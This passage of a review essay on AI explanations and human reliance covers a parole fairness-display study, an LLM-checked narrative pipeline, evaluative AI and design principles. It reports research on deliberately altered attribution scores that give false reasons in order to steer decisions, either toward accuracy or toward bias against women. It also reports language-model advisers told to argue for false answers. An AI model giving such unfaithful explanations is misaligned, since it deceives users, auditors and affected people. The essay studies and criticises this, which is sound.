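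*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* suggests a more targeted warning, in which software would find and highlight contradictions in an explanation. The suggestion is based on its finding that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers did not test the highlighting. Wrong answers with consistent explanations are more dangerous, and the highlighting would not help with them.

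### Displaying a model's bias

Most explanations describe a single decision, and a reader cannot see discrimination in one case. A bias display shows how the model treats whole groups, so that people can take any bias into account. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested such a display on parole decisions.

The researchers recruited 48 people in the United States, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant each prisoner parole. The profiles came from real American criminal records, but the researchers copied each criminal history across both sexes and both races so that neither attribute predicted reoffending. They added photographs to make the profiles more realistic.

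Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation and some with both a recommendation and a bias display. The display measured bias as the difference between racial groups in how often a refusal of parole was correct. If 70% of the white prisoners and 50% of the Black prisoners whom the AI would refuse went on to reoffend, the bias would be 20 percentage points. A dashed line on a chart showed the total bias, and bars showed how much each input contributed to it. With a real model, one would calculate an input's contribution by shuffling its values among the prisoners and measuring how much the total bias changed.

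Daish and colleagues had no real model, so they simulated both the recommendations and the bias figures. The recommendations were right exactly half the time for every group. A random number generator produced the bias figures, with equal numbers of displays showing high and low bias.

For each participant, the researchers measured the size of the gap between groups, ignoring which group did better, because opposite biases would otherwise cancel out in the average. The last row of the table gives the accuracy gap expected from people with no bias.

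| Average gap, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI advice (16 decisions) | With advice and bias display (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy, Black and white prisoners | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Parole refusals, men and women | 22.9 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Parole refusals, Black and white prisoners | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Accuracy gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

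Seven of the ten gaps tested shrank significantly, and the researchers conclude that bias displays reduced both sex and ethnic bias compared with unaided decisions. The gain over balanced AI advice without a display was much smaller. The researchers call it marginal in the abstract but significant in the conclusion.

The different numbers of decisions cast doubt on even the main result. Someone with no bias who judges 60% of prisoners correctly, about the average in all three conditions, might by chance be right about three of four men and two of four women, a gap of 25 points. The gap expected by chance falls from 27 points with 8 decisions to 14 with 32, and the measured accuracy gaps are slightly below the chance figures in every condition. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation of this problem before the study found no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that chance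 could account for most or all of the decline in the gap. Comparing only eight decisions per person in each condition would be a fairer test.

The study also found that the share of refusals that were correct rose from 45% when people decided alone to 53% with advice and 63% with the display. The 45% average is hard to reconcile with 60% accuracy. Half of the prisoners reoffended, so anyone who was right about more than half of them overall must also have been right in more than half of their refusals. The low figure may come from the way the study averaged results from people who refused very few prisoners.

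The display's figures were random, so they could not have informed people. If the display helped, it may have done so by reminding people to be fair. The researchers doubt this because they varied the order of the conditions, but a chart can remind people of bias whenever it is on the screen. Real figures might work better, or they might make people trust a seemingly fair model too much. A company that controlled the figures could also use them for fairwashing.

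Participants found the tool less usable with the display. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, they rated it 76 without AI, 73 with recommendations and 65 with the display. Although they had watched a video on how to read the chart, they correctly identified the amount of bias only 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60%. They also followed the AI's recommendations about as often with the display as without it.

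### Checking a narrative before release

An organisation can check each narrative against the technical explanation before anyone receives it, rather than rely on readers to notice mistakes. This addresses plausible falsehoods, such as a letter that presents a strength as a weakness. Musicco and colleagues built a system that checks narratives this way for predictions of diabetes and stroke.

The system first records the prediction, the patient's data and the SHAP values in a fixed file. One language model plans the text for a patient, a clinician or a data scientist, and a second step turns the plan into prose. A reviewer running on a different language model then compares the text with the file. It checks that the text contains nothing made up, correctly states whether each input raised or lowered the prediction, makes no claims about causes or treatment, and suits its reader. If it finds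 a fault, it sends the text back with instructions, up to twice.

The reviewer does catch errors, but the finished texts were not always more faithful than those a language model wrote from a single prompt without review. For clinicians and data scientists, both kinds of text were correct almost 100% of the time about whether each input raised or lowered the predicted risk. For patients, the reviewed texts gave the correct direction in only 70% of cases, compared with 99% for the single-prompt texts. Vague wording may explain part of this, since the patient texts deliberately left out figures and the scoring software may not always have recognised a direction. But patients also learn little from a text that doesn't make clear whether blood pressure, for example, raised or lowered their predicted risk.

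The patient texts also moved inputs that a person can change, such as body mass index, above inputs such as age. This may help a patient decide what to do, but the order no longer shows which inputs most affected the model's output.

Three other language models ranked the texts for each audience and put the system's patient texts first despite their weaker fidelity. Five clinicians, five data scientists and five lay readers standing in for patients each rated six texts. Clinicians rated their understanding of the factors behind the prediction at 4.7 out of 5, and lay readers rated theirs at 4.2. The study did not test that understanding, and participants did not compare the texts with another system's or use them to make a decision. The study shows that people find such texts clear, but not that checking the texts protects readers.

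Checking each letter takes extra computation and time. It also cannot detect mistakes in the SHAP values. A letter that truthfully mentions income but omits gender could pass unless the file lists gender as required.

### Evidence for and against

An ordinary explanation supports the AI's recommendation even when the recommendation is wrong. The researcher Tim Miller has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and the person decides. A loan officer inclined to refuse an applicant might see that she has a large car loan, which supports a refusal, and that she has never missed a payment, which counts against it.

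This could reduce overreliance, because there is no recommendation to follow, and it would make one-sided arguments harder to write. The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested also left the conclusion to the reader, although they still argued for one side. These answers made people rely more on their own judgement, including when it was worse than the AI's, and did not significantly improve accuracy.

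The main drawback may be that people lose the AI's recommendation. In the meta-analyses of earlier experiments, nearly all the benefit of AI assistance came from the prediction rather than the explanation. Two-sided evidence would have to help people a great deal to make up for that loss, at least where the AI is more accurate than they are. Where people and the AI are about equally accurate, losing the recommendation matters less.

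Someone still has to select the evidence. Three strong points for a loan and three weak ones against it look balanced on the screen. Two-sided evidence helps a person who is about to decide, but it is less useful to an applicant the bank has already refused, who needs to know which reasons led to the refusal.

### Helpful but inaccurate explanations

The safeguards described so far are meant to make explanations more honest or readers more careful. In their second experiment, Li and Yin instead took the program that had altered attribution scores to make decisions less fair and used it to make decisions more accurate.

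The researchers first used a statistical method to combine the AI's recommendations with people's unaided judgements, which gave them a target that was generally more accurate than either. The program then adjusted the scores to steer readers towards this combined answer. For example, when the AI was probably wrong, the program could weaken the apparent case for its recommendation so that more people would reject it. As before, the program ignored the AI model's actual reasons.

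Between 46 and 84 people per task saw the altered scores. They made significantly more accurate decisions than people who saw SHAP or LIME scores in three of the four tasks: predicting income, predicting reoffending and detecting biased text. In the fourth task, detecting toxic text, people were already right more than 80% of the time. Participants again rated the altered scores about as transparent and useful as the ordinary ones.

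There is a case for using such scores. A parole officer wants to make the right decision, and the prisoner benefits from that too. Neither gains much from an exact account of a model that is wrong a third of the time. SHAP values are also only one of several accurate explanations. If faithful scores lead people to worse decisions, insisting on them may seem to put accuracy about the model above the interests of the people it affects.

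But besides simplifying, the altered scores give reasons that did not drive the model's output, which Meske and colleagues rule out as misrepresentation whatever the stakes. A loan officer might repeat those reasons to an applicant, who could then pay off the wrong debt. An auditor might miss a proxy for gender, and people who used the scores every day would learn the wrong things about when the model fails. Readers rated altered scores about as highly as ordinary ones whether the aim was to make their decisions more accurate or to bias those decisions against women, so they would have to trust whoever chose the aim.

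The strongest objection is that the deception may be unnecessary. The combined method produced a better answer than the AI, so the system could have shown that answer or warned people that the recommendation was doubtful. Li and Yin compared the altered scores only with SHAP and LIME, so their experiment does not show that false reasons work better than an honest warning. Until someone shows that, there is little justification for presenting the altered scores as explanations. A system might also present the scores as suggestions about which facts to weigh, without claiming that they describe the model, although they might then have less effect.

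### Ten design principles

The ten principles for Explanatory AI are recommendations that Meske and colleagues derived from the literature and their interviews. They say they have no evidence that the approach improves understanding, trust, decisions or safety. Nobody has yet built a system on all ten principles, but researchers have tested features that resemble some of them.

| Principle | Closest evidence |
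|---|---|
| Let readers choose between immediate help and teaching | Requests from home-care staff |
| Use the knowledge and reasoning of the reader's profession | Requests from care staff, but language models also wrote falsehoods that made sense in lending |
| Write explanations as coherent narratives | More reliance on right and wrong predictions alike, with no gain in accuracy, in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues |
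| Allow follow-up questions | Conversations were more persuasive than hints, even for false answers, in the experiments by Jones and colleagues |
| Leave out technical detail but stay faithful | People understood stories based on SHAP values better than the raw values |
| Check explanations more strictly when stakes are high | Musicco and colleagues tested automatic checks, but not their effect on decisions |
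| Adapt to the reader's expertise and language | A list of features helped only managers with high AI literacy |
| Offer text, speech and images | Requests from care staff for videos and spoken input |
| Show the essentials first and detail on request | Showing the AI's suggestion only on request was one of the designs that reduced overreliance in the study by Buçinca and colleagues |
| Filter out less relevant information | Shorter lists of reasons widened fidelity gaps between groups |

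None of this evidence tests a principle exactly as Meske and colleagues intend it. For example, the advisers in the conversation experiments had instructions to argue for false answers, whereas the principle on follow-up questions calls for safeguards against invented or overly agreeable replies. Still, the narratives and conversations that make explanations easier to accept also made wrong answers easier to accept, so the principles on narratives and follow-up questions depend heavily on the one about checking.

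The principles can also conflict. As Meske and colleagues point out, simplifying a text for a beginner may remove an important qualification, and beginners are the least likely to notice. A filter that removes unnecessary detail for a busy nurse may also hide a warning the nurse needs. The researchers recommend that domain experts decide before deployment which content a system may generate, and that staff be able to report errors for later review. If a system cannot verify an explanation, it should normally withhold it or mark it as unverified, and in high-stakes cases a person should confirm it. Withholding explanations, however, could leave a nurse on a busy shift with only a recommendation.
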